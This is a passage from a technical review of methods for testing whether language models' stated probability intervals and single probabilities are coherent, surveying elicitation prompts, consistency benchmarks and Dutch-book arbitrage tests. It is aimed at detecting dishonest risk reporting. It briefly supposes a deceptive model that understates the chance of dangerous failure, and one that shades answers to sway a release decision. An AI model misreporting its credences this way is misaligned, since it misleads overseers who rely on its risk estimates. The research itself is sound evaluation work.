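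With the interval prompt, the model gives two numbers for each candidate answer, "the smallest probability you consider plausible" and "the largest probability you consider defensible". The prompt includes the rule that the lower probabilities must not add up to more than 1. For open-ended questions, the model first writes its own list of possible answers.

The uncertainty score for one answer is the width of its interval. For a list of answers, the exact score is the width of the widest interval for any combination of them. That score takes too long to compute for long lists, so Yang and colleagues use an upper limit, 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities. If a list has two answers with lower probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the limit is 0.5.

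In the ensemble variant, several models, or several runs of one model, each give single probabilities, and the smallest and largest become the interval. If three runs give England 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the interval is 0.4 to 0.7. This measures disagreement but cannot test honesty, because the smallest and largest values are always coherent if each run's probabilities add up to 1, whatever the model's actual credences are. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) has the same limitation. It calculates bounds from an ensemble of adapters, which are small trained additions to a fixed model, instead of asking the model to state them.

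In the possibility variant, the model rates how plausible each answer is on a scale from 0 to 1, and how plausible it is that the right answer is missing from the list. Several rival answers can be rated 1, so the sum rules for probabilities don't apply. The uncertainty score is the second-highest rating divided by the highest, so top ratings of 0.8 and 0.4 give a score of 0.5.

### Results on synthetic and real questions

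Yang and colleagues built a task in which they could vary first-order and second-order uncertainty separately, to test whether the intervals isolate the second-order kind. The model sees pairs of letter strings and has to work out the rule that turns the first into the second. The rule moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet and then moves the last letter to the front, so APPLE becomes RNCCY. Each output letter also has a fixed chance of appearing in lower case, and the grading ignores case, so many versions of the output count as correct. More examples help the model learn the rule, but no number of examples lets it predict which version will appear.

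They ran the task mainly on GPT-5 mini. As they raised the chance of lower case from 0 to 0.5 with 80 examples, the ordinary confidence score showed steadily more uncertainty, the possibility score moved somewhat, and the interval and ensemble scores barely moved. Then they fixed the chance at 0.25 and varied the number of examples. With more examples, the model's error rate and the interval score both fell, but the ordinary score stayed high.

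They also tested whether each score could separate a model's wrong answers from its right ones on real questions. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and from MAQA and AmbigQA, which are open-ended. They drew 200 questions from each dataset, all with a single correct answer, and repeated the experiment five times.

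| Method | GPT-5: MMLU-Pro | GPT-5: MAQA | GPT-5: AmbigQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro: MMLU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro: MAQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro: AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stated confidence | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Confidence after listing four answers | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Interval | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Ensemble | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
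| Possibility | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The interval method had the best average rank of the ten methods tested, but almost all of its advantage over ordinary stated confidence came from Gemini. The two methods performed almost equally well on GPT-5. Both models are more than a year old, so it is uncertain how much the interval method helps current ones.

Another experiment compared a model's answers on AmbigQA with the answers that various decision rules would select from its stated probabilities. The rule that picks the answer with the highest lower probability matched the model's choices best, ahead of rules based on the highest upper probability, the highest single probability or the highest expected payoff. This is modest evidence that the lower probabilities are connected to how the model answers. However, the experiment did not give the model an incentive to misreport,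 and an answer with a high lower probability will often have a high upper probability too.

### The rule that removes contradictions

Yang and colleagues check each set of intervals before using it. If the lower probabilities add up to more than 1, the program discards the answer and asks again until the sum is 1 or less. This is sensible for their purpose, because they need usable intervals, but it removes the evidence an honesty check would look for. A sum above 1 for mutually exclusive answers is a sure loss, the most serious kind of contradiction, and the recorded data can never contain one.

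The discarded answers would be worth keeping, because counting them would show how often models contradict themselves even after an explicit instruction not to. If a model breaks the rule one time in five, the program discards, on average, one answer for every four it accepts. Yang and colleagues do not report how many answers were discarded.

The check can miss some contradictions. The method defines a test for the upper probabilities, which should add up to at least 1, but the program does not apply it because the score for a whole list uses only the lower probabilities. Suppose a model gives each of three answers a probability of 0.1 to 0.2, and one of them must be right. The lower probabilities add up to 0.3, so the intervals pass. But a bettor could buy a ticket on each answer for 0.2, spending 0.6 in total, and collect 1. The method also includes no questions about negations or groups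 of answers, so it cannot reveal failures of conjugacy, superadditivity or subadditivity.

An honest report can break the rule when the question is ambiguous. If graders accept both England and Wales, a well-informed model should give each a lower probability close to 1, so the two add up to almost 2. The rule is a coherence condition only when at most one answer can be correct. The ensemble prompt avoids this by asking how likely each answer is to be "given as a response".

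No published study appears to have counted violations of conjugacy or additivity in intervals that language models report. The closest evidence concerns single numbers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) asked six open-weight models for a separate confidence in each option of four-option multiple-choice questions, with no rule about the sum. The four confidences should total 100%, but they totalled about 135% to 243% when the prompt presented each option as the user's answer, and about 198% to 315% when it presented the option as the model's own. Interval reports might contain contradictions of similar size.

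### Prices, plausible ranges and defensible bounds

A prompt used as an honesty check must first define the lower and upper probabilities it requests, because an honest model can violate a coherence condition that does not apply to those quantities.

Asking for prices is the safest choice in theory, since the coherence conditions are about prices. A suitable prompt might read: "A ticket pays $1 if this event happens and nothing otherwise. State the highest price at which you would buy it and the lowest price at which you would sell it." Yang and colleagues' price prompt, written for single probabilities, asks for the most the model would pay for a bet on each answer and requires the prices to add up to exactly $1. A maximum buying price is a lower probability, and a cautious reporter's buying prices would normally add up to less than $1, so the sum rule forces the model back to single probabilities.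 A drawback is that some models treat bets differently from other requests, as Smolin and Wilder found for weaker models.

Plausible ranges are easier to understand but can violate even the weakest condition. Suppose a machine has 25 parts and exactly one has a hidden crack, which makes it certain to fail first. An engineer who has no idea which part is cracked is 96% sure, for each part, that its chance of failing first is 0. An honest 90% range for each part's chance therefore runs from 0 to 0. Someone who used these ranges as betting prices would give away a ticket on every part, although one ticket is certain to pay out. The engineer's ranges still don't contradict each other, because a 90% range may leave out unlikely values, and one of those values must occur among the 25 parts.

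If a reporter has one set of acceptable probability distributions and gives the smallest and largest probabilities in it for each event, the answers satisfy every coherence condition. The wording used by Yang and colleagues does not guarantee this, since it asks for the smallest "plausible" value and the largest "defensible" one, and a reporter may apply different standards to the two words. Suppose a model treats any probability of failure from 0.10 to 0.20 as plausible, and any from 0.05 to 0.30 as defensible. It reports 0.10 to 0.30 for failure. For no failure, its smallest plausible value is 0.80 and its largest defensible value is 0.95. Conjugacy requires the upper probability of failure to be 1 − 0.80 = 0.20, but the model has honestly reported 0.30. Using one word for both bounds fixes this, for example "the smallest and largest probabilities that you consider reasonable".

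### Sessions, repeated samples and stated rules

An evaluator can ask related questions together or each in a fresh session. Separate sessions suit a diagnostic test better. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) points out that a model that sees all the candidate answers at once can use arithmetic to make its probabilities add up.

Whether coherence applies across sessions is debatable. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), separate prompts are attempts to measure quantities that belong to a single probability distribution, so the same conditions apply. But Wang and Stengel-Eskin give the example of a model that knows nothing about a man named Kang Ji-hwan, yet gives 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. They note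 that this may not be strictly irrational, because a claim's appearance in a prompt could count as evidence for it, in which case the two answers rest on different evidence.

An evaluator can reduce this difficulty by listing every case in every prompt and asking for an interval on only one of them. Each prompt then gives the model the same information about the cases but none of its earlier answers.

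Repeated sampling helps to separate contradictions from chance variation. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses it for single probabilities, putting each belief question in its own context and taking the average of five answers as the reference belief. For intervals, the evaluator can average the lower and upper probabilities separately. If every run is coherent, the averages are coherent. Taking the lowest lower probability and the highest upper one would also preserve coherence, but one stray answer in five could widen an interval enough to hide a conflict among the other four.

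Wording can also change the probabilities a model gives. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests single probabilities for an event and its complement, and separately compares two descriptions of the same event. The second comparison gives a baseline for the effect of wording. Suppose a model's interval for "at least one dangerous failure" conflicts with its interval for the negation. If its interval for "one or more dangerous failures" differs from the first interval by as much, the conflict may be due only to phrasing.

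The last choice is whether to tell the model the constraint. Leaving it out tests whether the model's answers fit together without help, while stating it mainly tests whether the model can follow an arithmetic instruction. An evaluator could run both versions and compare the results. The program should ask again only when it cannot parse an answer, and should record every answer it can parse, including intervals whose lower end exceeds the upper.

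### Writing questions that divide the possibilities

A coherence test is useful only if the questions have the logical relation it assumes. *Probability Contracts* (2026) addresses this for single probabilities by fixing in advance the event, the available evidence, how the output maps to events, and the relations to check.

Consider a pair that looks like a question and its negation:

- Will the system fail dangerously next year?
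- Will the system operate safely throughout next year?

Both answers could be "no", because the company might never release the system or might withdraw it in March without any incidents. Suppose an honest model believes there is about a 10% chance of dangerous failure, a 70% chance of a full year of safe operation, and a 20% chance that the system does not run all year but has no dangerous failure. It reports 0.08 to 0.12 for the first question and 0.65 to 0.75 for the second. The upper probabilities add up to only 0.87, so the test shows a sure loss of 0.13 even though the model's answers are consistent.

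The repaired pair uses one description of the event, and changes only whether it occurs:

- Will at least one dangerous failure of the system occur between 1 January and 31 December 2027?
- Will no dangerous failure of the system occur between 1 January and 31 December 2027? (If the company does not release the system, the answer is "yes".)

Both prompts should also contain the same definition of "dangerous failure", such as an incident that kills or seriously injures someone. If one prompt is about "more than three incidents", the prompt for its negation should say "three or fewer", because "fewer than three" leaves out exactly three.

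Partitioned questions can fail by missing a case:

- Will the first dangerous failure result from deliberate misuse?
- Will the first dangerous failure result from a malfunction?
- Will there be no dangerous failure?

If a nurse types the wrong dose into a working system, the resulting failure fits none of these. If a model reports 0.05 to 0.10, 0.10 to 0.15 and 0.60 to 0.70, the upper probabilities add up to 0.95, and the intervals again seem to imply a sure loss. Adding a fourth question fixes this: "Will the first dangerous failure result from any other cause, including an honest mistake by a user or a cause that nobody identifies?" If the model answers 0.10 to 0.20, the four intervals are coherent.

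The prompt also needs the word "first". Without it, misuse could cause one failure in May and a malfunction another in August, so both answers would be "yes" and the rules for exclusive events would not apply. A single incident can have two causes, so the prompt needs a rule such as "if misuse and a malfunction both contributed, count it as a malfunction".

An evaluator can check the questions by writing down different ways the year could go, including odd ones such as a cancelled release, and answering every question for each. In each scenario, exactly one question in a dual pair or a partition should get a "yes". Wang and Stengel-Eskin automate part of this work for factual claims. They use a language model trained to recognise when one sentence implies or contradicts another, and give less weight to rival claims that repeat each other or do not contradict the main claim. An evaluator could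 use such a model to flag bad questions, but a missing case would still be hard to find because it does not appear in any sentence.

### Whether stated ranges are too narrow

When models' stated ranges can be checked, they usually turn out to be too narrow. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. The models' 95% intervals, which should contain the true value about 95% of the time, contained it between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Longer reasoning made the intervals wider relative to the estimates but did not make them more reliable.

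Models' intervals for future quantities are better, though still too narrow. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked eleven models 1,000 questions with numerical answers and let them search a collection of news articles. No model's 90% intervals contained the true value 90% of the time. The best, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained it 79.1% of the time. When the prompt did not specify a confidence level, the figure fell from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval prompt of Yang and colleagues doesn't specify a level either, so it leaves open how unlikely a value can be and still count as "plausible".

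Earlier work had found the same pattern. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on rough estimation problems, and their 99% intervals contained the answer 65% of the time on average. The problem has persisted in newer models. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test of data analysis, GPT-6 Astra's 95% intervals for the size of causal effects contained the true value 46% of the time. Across the twelve models tested, about 72% of the intervals that missed had roughly the right centre but were too narrow.

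These ranges are for quantities with known values. Nobody can check an interval of 0.05 to 0.20 for the probability of a single event in the same way, because the interval is compatible with the event happening and with it not happening. The population percentages are the closest to probabilities, because the percentage of Americans who have smoked is also the probability that a randomly chosen American has. Hobor and colleagues corrected most of the overconfidence by using questions with known answers to estimate how much to widen the intervals. Questions about an untested AI system have no known answers, and a correction learned from other questions might not work for them.

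If models give lower and upper probabilities that are too narrow, honest models will give contradictory answers more often. Suppose a model reports 0.25 to 0.35 for failure and, in another session, 0.50 to 0.60 for no failure. The second answer implies 0.40 to 0.50 for failure, which does not overlap the first, so the answers incur a sure loss of 0.05. Doubling the width of both intervals around the same centres gives 0.20 to 0.40 for failure and 0.45 to 0.65 for no failure. The second answer now implies 0.35 to 0.55 for failure, which overlaps the first, so there is no sure loss. The answers still violate conjugacy, which does not become easier to satisfy as the intervals widen.

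## Consistency tests that use single probabilities

Since 2023, researchers have tested whether the single probabilities that language models give are consistent with one another. These tests show how often models contradict themselves, what makes the contradictions larger or smaller, and whether more coherent models forecast better. None of the experiments described here gave a model a reason to mislead, so they do not show whether a contradiction is a sign of dishonesty.

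In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked how people could evaluate a system that makes better decisions than they do. Nobody can be certain whether a superhuman chess engine has judged a difficult position correctly. But if a board has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating it cannot change who is winning, so the engine's estimate should stay the same. The engine Leela Chess Zero usually passed such tests, but in a few positions its estimate of a player's winning chances changed by up to 69% when the researchers rotated or mirrored the board.

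They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for the probabilities of 175 future events and of their negations. The two probabilities should sum to 1, but the sums were off by an average of 0.34 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.10 for GPT-4. When they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together, the share of pairs whose sum was off by more than 0.2 fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But large disagreements between paraphrases of the same question became more common, rising from 12.5% to 17.3%.

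Fluri and his co-authors suggest that consistency tests could detect lies, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth, but they did not test this assumption. They also warn that their framework does not suit forecasts that affect their own outcome. For example, a prediction that a system will fail dangerously could prevent the failure by stopping the system's release.

### Ten checks on forecasts

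*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) presents a benchmark built around ten checks. It tested eight language models, including GPT-4o, o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. For each check, a language model wrote logically related questions and rejected any that lacked the intended relation. The model being tested then answered each question separately.

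One way to measure the size of a contradiction is to imagine a market that opens with the model's probabilities as its prices. A trader who moves the price of an event from q to p gains ln(p/q) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it doesn't, where a negative number is a loss. The size of the contradiction is the largest gain a trader can guarantee by moving the prices.

Suppose a model gives a claim 0.5 and its negation 0.6. If the trader moves these prices to about 0.4495 and 0.5505, the total gain is about 0.01 whether the claim is true or false, and no other choice guarantees more. For a claim with probability a and a negation with probability b, the measure is

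−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

In the example, the two square roots are √0.2 ≈ 0.447 and √0.3 ≈ 0.548. They add up to about 0.995, and −2 ln 0.995 is about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues used 0.01 as their threshold and counted a check as failed if the measure reached it.

The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. If a model gives a claim 0.89 and its negation 0.01, the total is again wrong by 0.10, but the measure is about 0.057. The first answer implies an 11% probability for the negation, eleven times the 1% the model gave it. The slack, the interval test's measure of sure loss, is 0.05 for both pairs. Dangerous failures may have small probabilities, so an evaluator might want a relative measure for intervals too.

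The table lists the ten checks. The last two columns, one for questions from prediction websites and one for questions from news articles, give the correlation between the size of a forecaster's violations and its Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecaster's probabilities and the outcomes, which are 1 for events that happened and 0 for those that didn't. Lower scores are better, so a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

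| Check | What the stated probabilities must satisfy | Result if every answer is 50% | Correlation, prediction websites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Pass | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | Pass | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B), if A implies B | Pass | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | Pass | 0.20 | 0.02 |
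| And | P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 and at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | Pass | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B) and at most their sum | Pass | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | Fail | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | Fail | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | Fail | 0.78 | 0.75 |
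| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | Pass | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check tracked accuracy best, with a correlation of 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on the other. The negation check was unreliable. Its correlation was 0.60 on questions from prediction websites, but −0.36 on news questions, where forecasters that violated it more tended to be more accurate. This suggests that dual questions, the simplest test an evaluator could run, may also be unreliable.

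Part of the overall correlation probably arises because stronger models are better at both consistency and forecasting. Paleka and colleagues also correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and found 0.55 for the prediction websites and 0.38 for news. The conditional check correlated more strongly with the Brier scores than the exam did on both sets. Still, the 0.92 is the highest of 40 correlations they calculated from a small group of models, so luck may have inflated it.

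A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks, although its answers are useless. Both conditional checks are among the three it fails, which may help to explain why they track accuracy better. None of the interval conditions defined earlier mentions conditional probabilities, but the linear program can include them. If a model reports l to u for the probability of B given A, the requirement is

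l × P(A) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ u × P(A),

which is linear in the probabilities of the outcomes. Suppose a model gives misuse 0.05 to 0.10, and gives 0.20 to 0.40 to the chance that someone dies if misuse occurs. Then the probability of misuse with a death must be between 0.01 and 0.04. If the model reports 0.06 to 0.08 for it, the three answers together guarantee a loss.

### Repairing the contradictions

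If consistency is correlated with accuracy, making a forecaster more consistent might make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with ArbitrageForecaster, a program wrapped around GPT-4o mini. For each question, it generated related questions, collected the model's forecasts for all of them, and returned the price that the best trader would set for the original question. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

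*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) restates a theorem by Predd and colleagues. For any incoherent set of probabilities, the nearest coherent set gets a better total score whatever happens, as long as "nearest" is defined to match the scoring rule. Suppose a system answers 0.5 for a claim and 0.6 for its negation. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the nearest coherent pair is 0.45 and 0.55. Switching to that pair lowers the total squared error from 0.610 to 0.605 if the claim is true, and from 0.410 to 0.405 if it is false.

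The theorem guarantees an improvement only in the total squared error across a set of questions, not in the error on each one. If the claim is true, for example, moving its probability from 0.5 to 0.45 raises the squared error on that question from 0.25 to about 0.30. ArbitrageForecaster returned only one repaired answer from each set, so the theorem did not guarantee that this answer would improve.

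More recent work suggests that the way to improve forecasts is to work on the reasons behind them. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and asked it about real events, along with the negation of each question, the other outcomes needed to complete a partition, and stricter or looser versions. Moving the answers to the nearest consistent set removed every violation and improved the Brier score on the original questions by 2.8%. A language model that reconciled the answers without special training also removed every violation, but made the Brier score 4.0% worse.

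Their own method trains a small model to read the forecaster's reasoning on all the related questions before revising each answer. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% and cut violations by 82% to 90%, depending on the type of violation. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%, so most of the gain in accuracy came from pooling evidence. An evaluator who sees only the final probabilities cannot tell which method produced them.

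Training a model to forecast better can reduce some contradictions and increase others. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model based on Qwen3-8B that learned from the outcomes of forecasting questions. On Paleka and colleagues' checks, its average violation of the "and" condition fell by 75%, but its violation of the negation condition rose by 46%, from 0.043 to 0.063.

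### Betting against all the answers at once

Checks on pairs of events can miss contradictions among single probabilities, as they can with intervals. Suppose a model gives each of three candidates a 50% chance of winning an election that only one can win. Any two of these probabilities can pass every check on a pair of events, because they add up to 100%. But a bettor can sell the model a ticket on each candidate that pays $1 if that candidate wins. At 50 cents each, the three tickets bring in $1.50, and the bettor has to pay out at most $1.

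Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, avoid this problem by testing all the answers together. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a profit.) They drew 100 stock-days, two stocks on each of 50 dates between August and December 2025. For each, they showed a model the stock's last 60 daily returns, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or more.

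Four ranges can form 16 events. Leaving out the impossible event and the certain one gives 14, such as "the return is between −1 and 1". The model answered a separate question about each event in a fresh session, without access to its other answers. Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers across 15 models and all variations of the experiment.

For each stock-day, a linear program then finds the best set of bets against the model. Let p₁, …, pₙ be the stated probabilities, and let Aᵢ be 1 if event i happens and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor chooses stakes b₁, …, bₙ, where a positive stake means buying tickets from the model and a negative stake means selling tickets to it. The sizes of the stakes, ignoring their signs, may add up to at most 1. The bettor's gain is

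b₁(A₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ(Aₙ − pₙ),

and the program makes the smallest gain over the four possible outcomes as large as it can. The result is the arbitrage profit, the gain per unit staked that a bettor can guarantee. The main difference from the interval test is that the bettor can buy and sell at the same price.

Like the slack for intervals, the arbitrage profit is a distance. It equals the smallest number d for which changing each stated probability by at most d can make the whole set coherent. In one set of answers from the experiment, a return from −1 to 0 had a probability of 0.4000, a return from 0 to 1 had 0.3833, and a return from −1 to 1 had 0.8167. The first two add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each of the smaller ranges and sells a third of a ticket on the larger one gains a third of that difference, 0.0111, in every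 outcome. Raising each of the first two probabilities by the same 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 removes the contradiction.

GPT-OSS-120B, the open-weight OpenAI model that Andrews and Sarkar used for most of their experiments, had the lowest average arbitrage profit, 0.002067. Its profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding cannot explain profits this large, because the model gave its answers to four decimal places, which can produce a profit of at most 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average, 0.1994. For a claim and its negation, the profit is half the difference between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities, so 0.002 corresponds to a sum of about 1.004 and 0.1994 to a sum of about 1.40.

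The most coherent model's profit was thus almost a hundred times smaller than the least coherent one's, while average Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157. The rankings by profit and by Brier score were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Coherence also separated the models more clearly, as 101 of the 105 possible pairs differed significantly in profit but only 32 in Brier score.

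This correlation is the best evidence so far that coherence can serve as a proxy for accuracy when outcomes are unknown, but it covers only next-day stock returns, which some of the models may have seen in training. Because the correlation is across models, it doesn't show that a given model's contradictory answers are less accurate than its other answers. It also doesn't show whether an accurate model would report its beliefs if it had a reason not to.

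Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how tightly logic connected them. The tightly connected sets yielded higher profits, by about 0.001 when the questions linked two stocks and 0.002 when they linked two days. An evaluator can therefore find more contradictions by connecting the questions more tightly, without asking more of them. Andrews and Sarkar also asked about returns on a single day two, five and ten years ahead, which nobody could check yet, and found average profits of 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077. The test works just as well for questions whose answers are not yet known, which is the main attraction of coherence for judging risk estimates.

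### Contradictions without a motive

Innocent details of the prompt can also cause large contradictions, so a contradiction is not always a sign of dishonest shading. Andrews and Sarkar added short personal remarks to the questions for GPT-OSS-120B, and most of them significantly increased the arbitrage profit, in some cases about tenfold. The largest increases came from "my gut says the probability is around 70%" and from an expression of optimism. Even mentioning the requester's morning coffee or a phone battery at 70% had a significant effect.

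A remark about 70% could produce contradictions by pulling every answer towards that number, since an event and its negation cannot both have a probability near 70%. The finding complicates any experiment on shading. Suppose an evaluator tells a model that its answer will decide whether a company releases a system, and the model's answers become less coherent. The model might be trying to influence the decision, or the extra sentence alone might have caused the change. The experiment would need control prompts with an irrelevant remark of similar length.

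GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in all five runs 95% of the time, and averaging the runs reduced the profit only modestly, so chance variation was not the main cause. The profit fell when the prompt stated how many past returns lay in each range, but rose when it included other useful information (the company's name or a news headline).

Asking about all 14 events in one prompt helped most, reducing the profit almost to zero, about the level that rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its negation together also reduced the profit, but pairing less closely related events increased it. Andrews and Sarkar conclude that the model may be able to give more coherent answers when the prompt leads it to reason across events. This is another reason to ask the questions in an honesty test in separate sessions.

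Asking related questions together does not make every system more consistent. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. They used 160 cases in which exactly one of three labels applies, such as whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, they asked Jev for the probability that it applies and the probability that it does not, which should sum to 1. The sums were off by 0.064 on average, and this figure was the same when they sent all the questions about a case in one request.

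They also measured how much of the violation could be due to chance. They asked every question twice to measure Jev's random variation, then estimated that a coherent system with the same variation would show an average violation of 0.013. Jev's average violation was about five times as large. An interval test could use the same method to set its threshold.

Because exactly one of the three labels applies, their probabilities should average 1/3, whichever label is correct. Jev's averaged 0.380, so it leaned towards "yes" on these questions. Unlike a violation in a single pair, this average can show the direction of an error.

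For the language model Qwen3.8-27B, the result depended on how Li and colleagues obtained the probabilities. When they calculated them from the model's tendency to begin its answer with "yes" or "no", the average violation was 0.293, and the two probabilities usually added up to less than 1. When they asked the model to state its probabilities, the average violation was 0.122, and the total was more often above 1. The model seemed to make opposite errors on the same questions, so at least part of the incoherence came from the method of measurement. An evaluator would be wrong to treat it all as misreported belief.

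### Training against contradictions

Developers usually judge a model's confidence by its calibration, such as whether about 70% of the claims it rates 70% likely are true. Calibration does not guarantee coherence. If half the claims in a test are true, a model that answers 50% to everything is perfectly calibrated on that test, but it would also give each of three candidates in an election a 50% chance of winning, for a total of 150%.

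*Rethinking LLM Confidence* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) proposed a benchmark, CoherenceBench, to test whether a model's confidence estimates behave like coherent beliefs. It measures structural coherence, faithfulness and usefulness. Models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time. This is like rating a candidate less likely to win by at least 1% of the vote than by at least 5%. Common methods of improving calibration left the structural violations unchanged. Training on human feedback and having models reason step by step made the estimates more useful but did not restore coherence.

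A companion abstract, *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, concludes that current confidence estimates cannot be interpreted as coherent probabilities. This supports the sceptics' doubt that these estimates reflect settled beliefs.

Matta and colleagues also trained a model to avoid contradictions. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation, penalises the model according to how much a bettor could gain from its answers to four types of related questions. It improved structural coherence more than training on the Brier score did, including on questions unlike those used in training.

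Low exploitability can also result from extreme confidence. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) found that a model with 7 billion parameters and near-zero incoherence was also near-maximally confident on most questions. A model that gives one outcome a probability of 1 and every other outcome 0 cannot be exploited, even if it has chosen the wrong outcome. Once developers have trained a model to avoid contradictions, a lack of contradictions is weaker evidence that its answers come from a settled belief.

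### What a complete test can settle

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, explains that if a model passes a test covering all its answers together, those answers are coherent, because de Finetti's theorem works in both directions. No other check of the same answers could then show them to be incoherent. Passing the ten separate checks of Paleka and colleagues does not guarantee this.

Likewise, if the reported intervals pass the full interval test, the credal set accounts for all of them, and no further coherence test of those intervals can fail. With either test, new questions may still expose a contradiction. Andrews and Sarkar note that the arbitrage profit cannot fall as the evaluator adds events.

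Even a complete test of coherence does not test honesty. Andrews warns that the distribution behind a coherent set of answers could be arbitrary. Andrews and Sarkar describe coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to its "true" beliefs.

Andrews also points out that the choice of axioms matters. The standard theory of rational choice assumes that a decision-maker has one probability distribution, and it rules out ambiguity aversion, which is a preference for known risks over unknown ones. Weaker theories allow it, for example by letting the decision-maker consider a set of distributions and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Interval credences also rest on sets of distributions, so they have a clear advantage over single numbers in accommodating ambiguity aversion.

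Suppose a model honestly holds an interval of 0.05 to 0.20 for dangerous failure and 0.80 to 0.95 for no failure. These intervals satisfy every coherence condition. If an evaluator requires one number for each question, a cautious model might answer with the most it would pay for each ticket, 0.05 and 0.80. These add up to 0.85, so the arbitrage profit is 0.075. The deceptive model in the first section gave the same two answers when it hid the danger by reporting 0.05 for failure instead of its actual credence of 0.20. A test on single probabilities therefore cannot distinguish the two models, but an interval test lets the cautious model show that it has not contradicted itself.

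This tolerance lets a model avoid contradictions by committing to very little. The same problem arises without intervals. Mohammad and Hasan, in *Coherence Under Commitment*, observe that a model can pass a negation check by declining to endorse either a claim or its negation, so they measure commitment as well as consistency. For an interval, the natural measure of commitment is its width.

The table compares the two kinds of single-probability test with the interval tests. Researchers have not validated any of them as a test of honesty.

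| | Separate checks on single probabilities | Linear program on single probabilities | Interval tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator asks for | One probability for each of a few related questions | One probability for every event on a list with known logical links | A lower and an upper probability for every event on such a list |
| What counts as failure | A violation above a chosen threshold, such as 0.01 for Paleka and colleagues | An arbitrage profit larger than rounding and chance can explain | A sure loss or, under the stricter conditions, an endpoint that no distribution in the credal set reaches |
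| How the test treats ignorance | The model must choose a number, and 50% for everything passes seven of the ten checks | The model must choose numbers that fit one distribution, however little it knows | The model can give a wide interval, and vacuous intervals for every event pass |
| What researchers have validated | A link with accuracy in models of 2024, strong for conditional questions and unreliable for negations | A rank correlation of 0.91 with accuracy across the 15 models of Andrews and Sarkar, for stock returns only | The mathematics of the conditions, but not their use on intervals from language models |

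## How large a distortion the interval conditions can detect

One can work out how large a distortion must be before a condition fails by starting from honest answers, changing them by a known amount and applying the definitions. The resulting thresholds are derived, not found by experiment.

### One question and its negation

Let A be the claim that a system will fail dangerously. Suppose a model's honest credence intervals are 0.30 to 0.40 for A and 0.60 to 0.70 for not-A. Conjugacy holds because 0.40 + 0.60 and 0.30 + 0.70 both equal 1.

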